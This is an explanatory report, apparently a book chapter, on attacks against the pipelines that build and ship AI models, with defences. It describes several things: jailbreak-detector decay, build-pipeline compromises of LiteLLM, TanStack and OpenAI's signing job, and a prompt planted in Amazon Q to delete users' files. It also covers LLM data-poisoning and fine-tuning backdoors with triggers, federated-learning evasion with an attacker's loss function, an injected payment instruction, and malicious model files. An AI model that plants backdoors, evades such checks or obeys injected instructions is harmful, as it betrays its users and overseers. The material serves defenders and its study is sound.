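In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) extended the test to more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They trained four types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014. The table gives the results for LightGBM, a decision-tree method that had the best F1 score on apps from the training years.

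| Apps tested | F1 score | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.49% | 1.74% | 2.69% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.48% | 50.51% | 1.85% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.24% | 64.10% | 1.30% |

Scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered in 2019 to 2022, and fell again between 2023 and 2024, so the table does not show a steady yearly loss. The share of malware missed is a better guide than F1. Pendlebury and colleagues showed that F1 falls when a test contains less malware, even if the detector finds the same share of it, and Haque and colleagues had trouble finding enough malware for 2017 and for 2023 onwards. On a different collection of apps, which ended in 2018, LightGBM declined much less. It missed 22% of malware a year after training, 48% after two years and 45% in the years that followed.

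A blocked update can be hard to notice. The last column of the table shows that false alarms became rarer as the detector aged, so a user would have had fewer interruptions while more than half of the malware got through without a warning.

Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared models that were never retrained with models of the same type that were retrained on every new batch of samples. A small neural network averaged 82.48% accuracy without retraining and 96.66% with it, so it made about five times as many errors without retraining. The models had to distinguish one family of malware from another, not malware from harmless apps, and the samples dated from 2005 to 2020. The team tuned both groups of models on the test data, which makes all the scores look better than they would in use.

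The team then tried retraining only when a statistical check showed that the samples had changed. With one such check, accuracy was 94.80% and the team trained 58% fewer models. A supplier can therefore skip many updates with little loss of accuracy if it chooses the right ones to skip. An attacker would instead block the updates that follow a large change.

Chatbot filters also become less effective if they aren't updated. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. They trained one detector on the first month of a ten-month collection of prompts from 2023 and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. In another comparison, weekly retraining reduced the share missed from 4% to 0.3%, even though the detector labelled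 the new examples itself. Because the prompts are three years old and the team partly simulated their spread using votes on a website where people shared them, the results show that such a filter can decay within months but don't establish how fast a current one would.

Retraining does not fully solve the problem. The extended version of the earlier Android study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that detectors may perform unevenly over time even with regular retraining. *Trident* adds that retraining is slow and expensive when experts have to label the new samples. A blocked device should therefore be compared with one that received the updates its supplier would actually have sent, not with one that has a perfect detector.

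None of these studies measured obstacle detectors, so the supplier would need its own measurements to know how quickly version 41 gets worse. Nobody redesigns cables to fool a drone, but builders put up new types of pylon, and customers send drones to places the training pictures did not cover. The supplier can warn operators about the cable as soon as it knows of the flaw, and they can then keep frozen drones away from lines of that type. Before it can warn them about decay, somebody has to label recent pictures and test version 41 on them.

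## How do attackers get into the systems that build and publish AI software?

If an attacker gets into the drone supplier's build pipeline and swaps the detector's weights for their own before the signing step, the pipeline will sign and publish the attacker's file as version 43, and the drones will install it. The attacker doesn't need to fake an update or replay an old one.

The pipeline holds the secrets needed to publish a genuine release. No engineer types in passwords while a publishing job runs, so the supplier gives the job credentials for each step. Many of these are tokens, strings of characters that work like passwords for programs. Any code that runs inside the job may be able to use or copy the tokens, and a lot of other people's code runs there, including dependencies, test tools and security scanners. Kiran Raj of the security company Endor Labs, quoted in ITPro's *LiteLLM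 PyPI compromise*, believes one criminal group deliberately chose such tools because they run where valuable credentials are likely to be.

### Three ways in

Most of the projects in this section keep their code on GitHub, a website for sharing and reviewing code. Many build it with GitHub Actions, a service that runs a fixed list of steps, called a workflow, in response to an event such as an engineer starting a release. They publish through package registries, public stores from which other people's computers install packages automatically. The main registries are PyPI for the Python language and npm for JavaScript.

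The most direct way in is to steal a publishing credential. A registry accepts a new version from whoever presents the project's token, so a thief can upload a malicious package without changing the code on GitHub, where reviewers will find nothing wrong. This may have happened to MemOS, a memory system for language models and AI agents. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* reports that the malicious npm versions came from an account that had published genuine ones, but that these versions had not gone through the project's usual build. The security company Socket took this as a sign of a stolen account.

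An outsider can also get code into a build by proposing a change to an open-source project. These proposals are called pull requests, and a workflow often tests them before anyone has read them. This is fairly safe if the test job has no access to secrets. But GitHub also offers a trigger called pull_request_target, which runs a workflow with the project's own rights. If that workflow runs the outsider's code, the outsider gets those rights too.

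Attackers can also poison a dependency. Many packages can run a script during installation, so a build that installs a malicious version may run the attacker's code even if the finished product never uses the package. The attacker doesn't have to know in advance whose builds will install the malicious version.

### Axios and OpenAI's signing job

A poisoned dependency put the certificate for OpenAI's Mac programs at risk. Attackers compromised Axios, a widely used JavaScript library for making web requests, and on 31 March 2026 a GitHub Actions workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac programs downloaded and ran the malicious version 1.14.1. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the workflow had access to a signing certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and Atlas, and to the material for notarization, Apple's separate approval of a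 program. By default, macOS blocks programs that have not been notarized.

OpenAI named two configuration errors. The workflow identified one of its ready-made steps by a floating tag, which its owner can move to different code at any time, instead of a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code. The workflow also had no minimum age for new packages, so it could install a new version of Axios immediately after its release.

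OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably failed to copy the certificate, based on when the malware ran, when the job received the certificate, the order of the job's steps and other factors it did not list. OpenAI published no timings, but its explanation suggests that the malware ran before the job received the certificate, in which case the order of the steps was the main reason the certificate wasn't copied.

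OpenAI hired outside investigators, confirmed that nobody had altered its published software, and found that it had expected every notarization made with the old signing material. These checks could show that nobody had yet misused its certificate, but they couldn't rule out that someone had a copy, so OpenAI replaced it. A thief with the certificate could have signed malware as OpenAI's, without the new cryptographic attack that Flame's operators had needed to make their program pass as Microsoft's.

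OpenAI announced the replacement certificate on 10 April but gave users until 8 May to update. If it had revoked the old certificate at once, macOS might have blocked new downloads and first launches of genuine programs. OpenAI promised to revoke it sooner if it saw any misuse. It had also stopped new notarizations with the old certificate, so macOS would block a newly made fake unless the user overrode the warning. The delay seems reasonable because of this second check. A supplier whose devices check only a signature would have to choose between leaving them exposed for a month and cutting off those that had not yet updated.

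### LiteLLM in March 2026

Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library from BerriAI, twice in 2026. The library lets a program use language models from many providers through a single interface, and an installation often has access to its user's keys for all of those providers. ITPro reported that LiteLLM had more than 95 million downloads a month.

The first attack began in another company's product, Aqua Security's Trivy, which scans software for known flaws. It went through these steps:

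1. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfigured pull_request_target workflow in Trivy and stole an access token, according to Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* (2026).
2. Aqua disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at the same moment. In Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), the company explains that this took a few days, during which the attackers could have used a token that still worked to copy the new secrets.
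3. On 19 March, the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags on Trivy's GitHub action, the ready-made step that other projects add to their workflows, to malicious code. Pipelines that used one of those tags now ran a program that stole their secrets.
4. LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy without a pinned version, according to HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an account by someone who worked on the response. The malicious code sent LiteLLM's PyPI token to the attackers.
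5. On 24 March, the attackers used the token to upload LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) presents the link to Trivy only as a belief, but Akamai describes the same route, as does Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026). Several of these accounts identify the attackers as TeamPCP, a criminal group that became prominent in late 2025.

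The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's own build, so its code on GitHub did not contain the malware. In version 1.82.7, the malware ran when a program loaded the altered file. In version 1.82.8, it ran every time Python started, even if no program was using LiteLLM. It collected cloud credentials, database passwords, and the SSH keys that engineers use to log in to servers. It also collected environment variables, which are settings where programs often keep their keys for AI services.

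Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, disclosed the malware after it severely disrupted his computer. Proulx (2026), in *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, reports that the attackers then used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to suppress the disclosure, and within minutes exposed 70 of BerriAI's private code repositories. A project's own page can therefore be a poor place to look for warnings about it.

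Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. The LiteLLM team says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, while Snyk puts the quarantine at about 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first upload at 10:39. The team advises anyone who installed or upgraded LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00 that day to check for the malware, and this longer period is safer to use.

The number of victims is also uncertain. In August 2026, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Another company, CloudSEK, counted close to 2,500 exposed organisations, but eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*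 notes that estimates vary widely. According to an August analysis cited by SOCRadar (2026), the exposure began before the 40 minutes on PyPI, so some of the stolen data may have come from earlier stages of the campaign. A domain's presence in the archive also doesn't show that an attacker got into that company's systems.

On 27 March, the group published a malicious version of a package from Telnyx, a cloud communications company, apparently by using stolen credentials again. A flaw in one scanner's workflow had now led to malicious releases from two companies that had no part in making the scanner.

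### LiteLLM in October 2026

The LiteLLM team stopped all releases after the March attack, brought in Google's Mandiant security team to examine how it happened, and resumed releases on 30 March with a rebuilt pipeline. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the protections in place by October. Releases went through a private repository, PyPI accepted them only from an approved workflow, and the team signed its Docker images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Only an account tied to a particular laptop in the office could publish.

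On 21 October, this pipeline released malware as LiteLLM 1.107.0. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) sets out the sequence from the team's own investigation:

1. On 27 May, the team accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to its internal Agent Platform, a system for managing AI agents. It soon noticed and removed the file, and it identified the exposed keys as needing revocation. But it did not revoke the master key.
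2. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token. The AI agents needed the token to propose code changes, but it belonged to an owner of the team's GitHub organisation and carried all of that owner's rights.
3. That evening, the attacker used those rights to run workflows that captured the tokens of two engineers, and deleted the records of the runs minutes later.
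4. On 21 October, the attacker overrode the protection on the release code and changed the pipeline's source from the real BerriAI/litellm repository to a lookalike called Berri-AI/litellm.
5. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The malicious version reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC and the Docker registries at 11:46, and the attacker then deleted the records of these runs too.

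Early reports, including those from Help Net Security and IT-Administrator, gave a different origin for the tokens, repeating the team's first theory that the attacker had found them in log files. The team later described parts of its early updates as inaccurate or incomplete.

Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23, after an hour and 44 minutes, and by 14:20 the last Docker tags were gone or pointed to clean images. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims could be lower, since one company's automated builds may download the same package many times.

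Like the March malware, this version stole cloud and developer credentials. It also searched for the login files of the AI coding tools Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, and installed tools for running more code remotely. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen AWS logins gave access to, so a victim who waited until the next day to replace credentials would have been too late.

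No published account shows that the October attacker used anything stolen in March, and the key they did use leaked two months after the first attack. The attacker has not been identified. The repairs after March mainly made it harder to publish with a stolen PyPI token, but the October attacker had an owner's rights on GitHub and could change what the pipeline built. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware, and that the hardening after March did not prevent this.

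Days earlier, the team had also temporarily relaxed one of its new protections so that it could release bug fixes more often. Any two engineers could start and approve a release without the account on the office laptop, and the attacker had stolen the tokens of two engineers.

### Code from outsiders

Like Trivy, TanStack had a workflow that gave outsiders too many rights. TanStack makes JavaScript libraries for building websites, and one of its packages has more than 12 million downloads a week. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* (2026).

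The attackers who compromised TanStack first used a pull_request_target workflow that ran an outsider's code. This let them plant files in the build cache, where GitHub keeps files from one build to save time in the next. When the release workflow used the cache, their code ran inside it and read a temporary identity token from the computer's memory. According to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026), the code could exchange this token for a short-lived publishing token. The attackers therefore didn't need to steal any of TanStack's npm tokens, and the malicious packages had valid provenance records because the project's real pipeline had published them.

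The malware stole credentials from build systems and developers' computers, and the campaign spread to other projects. The affected releases included version 2.4.6 of Mistral AI's Python library for using its models and version 0.10.1 of a Python package from Guardrails AI. Removing an unnecessary dependency gives attackers one fewer way into a supplier's build. LiteLLM can send requests to Mistral's models, but its users were safe this time because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of installing Mistral's package.

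A similar attack had already hit Ultralytics, which publishes the YOLO models. These find objects in pictures, as the drones' detector does. In December 2024, an outsider got commands into the project's build by hiding them in the names attached to pull requests. The project's pipeline then published versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 containing a program that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. The first was on PyPI for about twelve hours, and the second, which the project had released as a fix, for about an hour. A few days later, the attacker used a PyPI token to publish two more versions.

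In July 2025, an outsider altered Amazon Q, a coding assistant that runs as an extension in the editor Visual Studio Code. A GitHub token in Amazon's build set-up had more permissions than it needed, which let the outsider add a prompt telling the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon included the prompt in version 1.84.0 of the extension, which had nearly a million installations, and replaced that version about a week later. According to Amazon, a syntax error had prevented the added code from running. The prompt could have changed the assistant's behaviour even though the outsider had not changed any model weights.

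### Stolen credentials, not altered models

Most of these attackers wanted credentials, as did those who attacked Tensorlake, whose service runs AI agents in isolated environments. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) identifies the malicious release as version 0.5.144 of the npm package that developers use to connect to the service. It appeared in October 2026, and researchers detected it about 11 minutes later, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). The package has about 12,000 downloads a week.

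Tensorlake's isolation worked, but the malware ran outside it, on the developer's own computer, during installation. The malware looked for npm and GitHub tokens, cryptocurrency wallets and the settings of AI development tools. It also tried to use stolen publishing accounts to release infected versions of the victims' own packages. In some circumstances, it could delete the files in a victim's home directory if the victim revoked a stolen GitHub token. A victim should therefore disconnect an infected computer before revoking its tokens from another machine.

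The published accounts of these cases report no change to a model's weights. Stolen credentials are easier to profit from than an altered model, because the same malware can collect them from thousands of companies and the thief can use or sell them without understanding the companies' products. To alter a detector usefully, an attacker would have to know what it does and choose a change that passes the supplier's tests. The evidence shows that attackers can get into the pipelines of AI suppliers, but not that they commonly use this access to change a model.

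Stealing credentials can be the first step towards replacing an AI model. The malware in MemOS looked for Hugging Face credentials, among others, and a thief with the right token could replace the owner's models there. The malicious MemOS npm plugin also exposed users' prompts to the attacker, so users had to assume that any password or key they had typed into a prompt was stolen too.

### Which controls would have held?

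Pinning dependencies, so that a build installs only the exact versions its engineers have chosen, would have helped in several cases. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected by the March attack because it used pinned versions, and OpenAI lists the lack of a fixed commit hash as part of the root cause of its own incident. But the pin has to identify the contents, not just the version. A pipeline that referenced Trivy's action by a version tag could still receive the malware, since the attackers had moved almost every tag. Pinning to a commit hash would have kept the pipeline on the old code.

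Pins also have to cover the dependencies of dependencies. SOCRadar names several AI development tools, including MLflow and CrewAI, that could bring in an unpinned copy of LiteLLM for people who had never chosen to install it. However, a pinned build receives no security fixes until someone changes the pin, and that person may choose a malicious version. Waiting before adopting new releases reduces this risk, because registries removed many of the malicious packages described here within hours.

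Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do later. With trusted publishing, a project gives the registry the name of an approved workflow, and the registry issues that workflow a temporary token for each release. Telnyx adopted this after the attack on its package. Trusted publishing would probably have stopped the March upload of LiteLLM if the team had also cancelled its permanent PyPI token. It did not stop the TanStack attackers, whose code ran inside the approved workflow, or the October attacker, who had changed what LiteLLM's workflow released.

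Credentials outside the registry need limits too. LiteLLM's AI agents only needed permission to propose changes, and a token limited to that would not have let the attacker override the protection on the release code. The master key should have stopped working in May. When a supplier finds a leak, it should revoke all affected credentials at once and confirm that they no longer work. Aqua replaced its credentials gradually, which may have given the attackers the new secrets as well.

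The main defense against attacks through outsiders' code is to test that code in a job that has no secrets and shares no cache with the release workflow. An engineer can then read the code before it runs anywhere more sensitive. This would have blocked the first step of the TanStack attack and probably that of the Trivy attack. It has few drawbacks, though tests that need a real credential have to wait for the engineer's review.

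Isolated signing means keeping the signing key away from any job that downloads or runs other people's code. If OpenAI had built the program in one job and passed the finished file to another that only signed it, the malicious Axios would have run where there was no certificate to steal. Axios could still have altered the program before it was signed, so isolation protects the key better than it protects the release. In October, LiteLLM's attacker obtained a signed release without having to steal the signing key. LiteLLM's team switched in November to keyless signing, which uses temporary credentials instead of a stored key. That leaves no permanent key to steal, but an attacker who hijacked the pipeline could still use it to sign malware.

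A second approver can stop a release that has passed every automatic step, if an attacker can't act as that person. LiteLLM's original approval rule might have stopped the attacker in October, who would have needed the account on the office laptop as well as the stolen tokens. But someone with an owner's rights may be able to change the rule, so it might also have failed. The approval is therefore safer in a separate system that the code's owners cannot reconfigure.

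The approver also needs something definite to check. A busy engineer could miss the extra hyphen in Berri-AI, but a program that compares the source with a fixed name would catch it. For the drones, the testers could record the hash of the quantized weights file they tested. The approving system, on a separate machine, could then refuse to sign any package whose weights had a different hash.

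## How can the model itself be altered?

An attacker can alter a model before the supplier signs it by interfering with the training data or the training itself. The supplier then signs the altered model as its own. After signing, an attacker has to change or replace the finished file, which a signature check can reveal if the device makes the check at the right moment.

Suppose a saboteur wants a drone to hit a cable. A detector that missed every cable would fail the supplier's tests, so the saboteur needs a backdoor. The altered detector should find cables as well as before, except those with a small yellow tag. The tag is the trigger, and the saboteur can hang one wherever they want a crash.

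### Poisoned training data

If the supplier trains on pictures from customers, the saboteur can become a customer and submit pictures of tagged cables labelled as empty sky. Companies that train language models take much of their text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they learn from so much text.

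Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random places. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. With three runs of every combination, they trained 72 models in total.

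To make each poisoned document, Anthropic's team took up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary document, added a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), and then added 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The team chose this effect because they could measure it as soon as training ended. They gave the models 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the replies, which measures how unpredictable a text is. A rise in perplexity of more than 50 means the text is noticeably damaged.

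A hundred documents were too few to plant the backdoor reliably in any of the models. With 250, the backdoor worked at all four model sizes, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Poisoning 0.1% of that data, a share that earlier researchers had tested, would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

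The team put the documents into the training data themselves, so they did not show that an outsider could get 250 of them past a company's selection and filtering. Anthropic thinks that getting access to the data was always the attacker's main difficulty. A filter for unreadable text would probably have removed most of these documents too. But Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text taken from Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset. They also cite Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), who taught a model chosen responses to secret prompts without including either in the training text, so a filter that searches for suspicious passages would not find any.

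The team also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training in which companies teach a language model to answer questions and refuse harmful requests. The largest model they trained had 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. In the first round of training, they did not test behaviours such as writing code with hidden flaws, which Anthropic notes earlier researchers found harder to plant than gibberish.

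The drones' detector works on pictures, so the figure of 250 may not apply to it. But the supplier shouldn't assume that its millions of good pictures make a few hundred bad ones harmless.

### Tampered fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Companies often buy these examples from outside contractors, and an attacker could get a job with one of those contractors.

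Souly and colleagues tested this with Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions, harmful requests followed by refusals, and harmful requests with a trigger followed by harmful answers. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. When the team raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the backdoor still worked about as well. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The altered Llama model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and its scores on standard ability tests hardly changed.

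This backdoor is closer to what a real attacker would want than one that produces gibberish, because it switched off a safety rule. It also required less of the attacker, who only had to supply examples and never touched the model.

An employee of the drones' supplier could alter the model without poisoning the shared dataset. With access to the storage where the training program saves its checkpoints, they could train the latest checkpoint a little longer on their own pictures and save it under the same name. A colleague who compared the two files would see nothing unusual. If the testers record the hash of the file they test, as the previous section suggested, the employee has to make the swap before the tests. If the training job also recorded a hash when it finished, the testers could detect a swap made between training and testing, provided the employee can't overwrite the record.

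### Training shared among many devices

Some suppliers never collect their customers' data. In federated learning, each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the change in the weights. The supplier's server averages the changes, adds the average to the shared model and sends the result to every device. A drone fleet could learn this way from sites whose owners don't want to hand over pictures. But each drone would then contribute to every other customer's next detector, and the supplier could not check the pictures that produced a drone's weight changes.

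*Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems* (Ma, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers who can alter only a device's training data from those who can also alter the weights it sends. Attackers in the second group can replace the shared model with their own. In a fleet of 1,000 drones, for example, the server divides each drone's change by 1,000, so a hostile drone can multiply its change by 1,000 to cancel the division. This is easy to spot because the change is far larger than any other drone's.

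A more careful attacker adds a second goal to the training on the hostile device. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, and the attacker uses this one:

L = (1 − α) × L_normal + α × L_distance

L_normal is low when the model gives correct answers on ordinary pictures and the attacker's answer on pictures with the trigger. L_distance is low when the new weights stay close to those of the last shared model. The attacker chooses α between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the change harder to detect but the backdoor weaker. The attacker can measure distance the way they expect the server to. For example, if the server checks the direction of the change, L_distance can be 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of weights, so it is close to 0 when they point the same way. Another method, Neurotoxin, puts the backdoor in weights that honest devices rarely change, so that later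 rounds of training are less likely to erase it.

Honest devices also differ. A drone that films pylons in snow will send changes unlike those from a drone in a desert, and a server that rejects everything unusual will lose what it could have learned from the drone in the snow. Ma and colleagues study an even harder arrangement, in which the devices transmit at the same moment and their radio signals add up in the air. (The "OTA" in their title refers to this over-the-air addition, not to over-the-air software updates.) The server receives only the sum, so it can't inspect any single contribution.

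In the defence proposed by Ma and colleagues, each device first measures its own change, including its size, its direction and how much of it is concentrated in the top 1% of weights. The server scores these measurements to sort devices into trusted, suspicious and malicious. It asks only the suspicious devices for a separate copy, which it examines layer by layer. It also records each device's conduct over many rounds. Ma and colleagues report that this made backdoors much less successful on several datasets, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. They also found that a defence that uses only one measurement fails against an attacker who trains to satisfy it. A supplier that adopted the method would still want to know what prevents a hostile drone from reporting false measurements.

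### Settings on a live service

An insider who can edit a model's settings can change its behaviour without any training. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. Grok then brought up claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

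xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did have a review process for prompt changes, but Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that the process "was circumvented in this incident". It promised additional checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. It also began to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where, in the words that IT-Online quotes, the public can review "every prompt change that we make to Grok".

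The account comes entirely from xAI, which did not say what happened to the people involved. The Decoder (2025) notes that the company had given a similar explanation for an incident three months earlier, in February, so it either had no review process then or had not improved it enough since. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders find a bad instruction in the official version, but it doesn't let them verify that the running chatbot uses that version. An employee who can bypass the review could perhaps bypass the publication too. A stronger measure would be a server that rejects any prompt a second person hasn't approved.

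The information a system consults while it works needs the same protection. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, give the example of an assistant that summarises a product review from a stored copy of the web. An attacker has hidden a line in the review saying that the user has authorised a payment. The assistant may treat this as an instruction and make the payment, although nobody has changed its weights or system prompt. Zhang and colleagues recommend logging the source and hash of each retrieved passage so that the system's operator can notice unexpected changes.

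### Files that run code when they load

Some model file formats can contain a program. The best-known is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. The instructions can make Python import and call a function, and ordinary pickle loading doesn't restrict which one. An attacker can therefore add a command that runs as soon as a user loads the file. The weights can remain correct, so the model still works and the user has little reason to be suspicious.

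Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, avoids this by storing no instructions. The file starts with a header that lists each block of weights by name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is the weights themselves. A program that reads the file only copies these numbers into memory and executes nothing from it. The code that runs the model has to come from somewhere else, so the user still needs a trustworthy source for it.

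*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examines the formats that five popular frameworks recommend. It looks most closely at formats that are presented as secure and that restore the whole model, including its structure, from a single file, as many users want. The table compares safetensors with some of the formats the paper covers.

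| Format | What the file contains | Can loading it run an attacker's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle without restrictions | Instructions for rebuilding any Python object | Yes, by design |
| PyTorch's weights-only mode | A pickle, from which the loader accepts only weights and simple values | It should not, but the model's code comes separately |
| Safetensors | A header and the weights | The file holds no code, but the model's code comes separately |
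| ONNX | The weights and a plan made of predefined operations | Unlikely |
| Keras in safe mode | The weights and a text description of the model's layers | It should not, but researchers found ways to do it |

Keras, a framework for building neural networks, describes a model's layers in JSON, a text format for data. Digregorio and colleagues found that a description could name an ordinary system function in place of a layer, and Keras would run it. The Keras developers then allowed only functions from trusted modules, mostly Keras's own, but the researchers showed that some of these functions could switch off Keras's safe mode. The third flaw was that Keras silently ignored the safe-mode option for files in an older format. The researchers found three more flaws in Skops, a library for saving models from the scikit-learn framework. In two of them, Skops checked one part of the model's description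 but acted on another.

The developers have fixed all six flaws, but the more general problem is that a text description that can call any function is effectively a program. Google's security team told the researchers that "models are code" and that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary. Users also have to install the fixes, and Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras versions from 2023 were still downloaded more than most newer ones.

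Hugging Face scans the files people upload to its hub. With the company's permission, the team uploaded seven malicious files and four harmless ones, several weeks after the flaws became public. The hub labelled four of the malicious files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and never produced a final result for the seventh. It also labelled two of the harmless files "Unsafe". The two malicious files labelled "Safe" were in the Skops format, which none of the hub's scanners supported, so the label meant only that no scanner could read them. Eleven files are too few to estimate a general error rate, but the test shows that a supplier can't treat the label as a guarantee.

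People seem to trust such labels. In a survey by the same team, 53 people who had shared or loaded models rated how comfortable they would be loading someone else's model. The average rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when the code switched on Keras's safe mode, and the number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8.

The drones' supplier can avoid most of this by shipping weights in a format that holds only numbers and keeping the code that uses them in the signed program. It also needs to require the same kind of format for models it downloads. Otherwise, code in a downloaded model could run in the supplier's training systems and give the attacker a way into the build pipeline.

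### Reused names on a model hub

Engineers usually fetch a model from a hub by a two-part name, made up of the account name and the model name. If the owner deletes the account, someone else may be able to register the same account name and upload a different model under the old model name. Programs that still use the old two-part name will then download the new model. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described this problem in 2025 and called it Model Namespace Reuse.

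The researchers found orphaned names in thousands of open-source projects and in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. They registered the name of a deleted account that Vertex AI still listed as verified, and uploaded a model with code that would connect back to them. They told SecurityWeek that they gained access to the environment the model ran in when Vertex AI deployed it. They also demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's service.

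A missing model causes an error, which may lead an engineer to investigate. The attack is harder to notice if the owner has moved the model to a new account. According to SC Media, there may then be no interruption between when the old name is retired and when the attacker's version appears. Google now checks daily for models whose authors have deleted their accounts, which protects customers who choose from Google's catalogue but not a supplier whose own training program contains an old name.

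As with the version tags in the Trivy attack, the remedy is to request an exact revision by its hash. A supplier can also keep its own copy of any model it builds on, with the added benefit that the model remains available if the owner deletes it.

An intruder at the hub could in principle replace models without taking over any names. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of the company's production systems in July 2026. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. According to Security Affairs, the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the systems that process uploads, so attackers can use training data files to run code too.

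Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host there). It went further for its container images and software packages, saying it had verified them as clean. The difference is understandable, because the company can compare its packages with its own builds, but only the uploaders know what more than two million models should contain. A blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that the intruder could have had the access to ship an unauthorised package even if none shipped. A customer who had recorded a model's hash before July could check whether that model had been altered by downloading it again and comparing the hashes.

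### Editing the stored weights

An attacker who controls a device can edit the weights of the models stored on it. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) tried this on the small models that Apple builds into its operating systems for jobs such as filtering text messages and ranking suggestions. They collected 1,137 model files and bundles from system images and devices, and could read learned weights in 368 of them without breaking any encryption.

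They chose a model that helps decide whether a device should group a user's events together or show the most recent one. They overwrote four weights (16 bytes) in its weights file and ran the model on eight test inputs. On seven, the answer changed from grouping to most recent with full confidence. On the eighth, the model was split evenly between the two. In a second model, a 64-byte edit changed the prediction from "Not Engaged" to "Engaged" on every input they tried. They found nothing in the code they inspected that checked the weights when a program loaded them.

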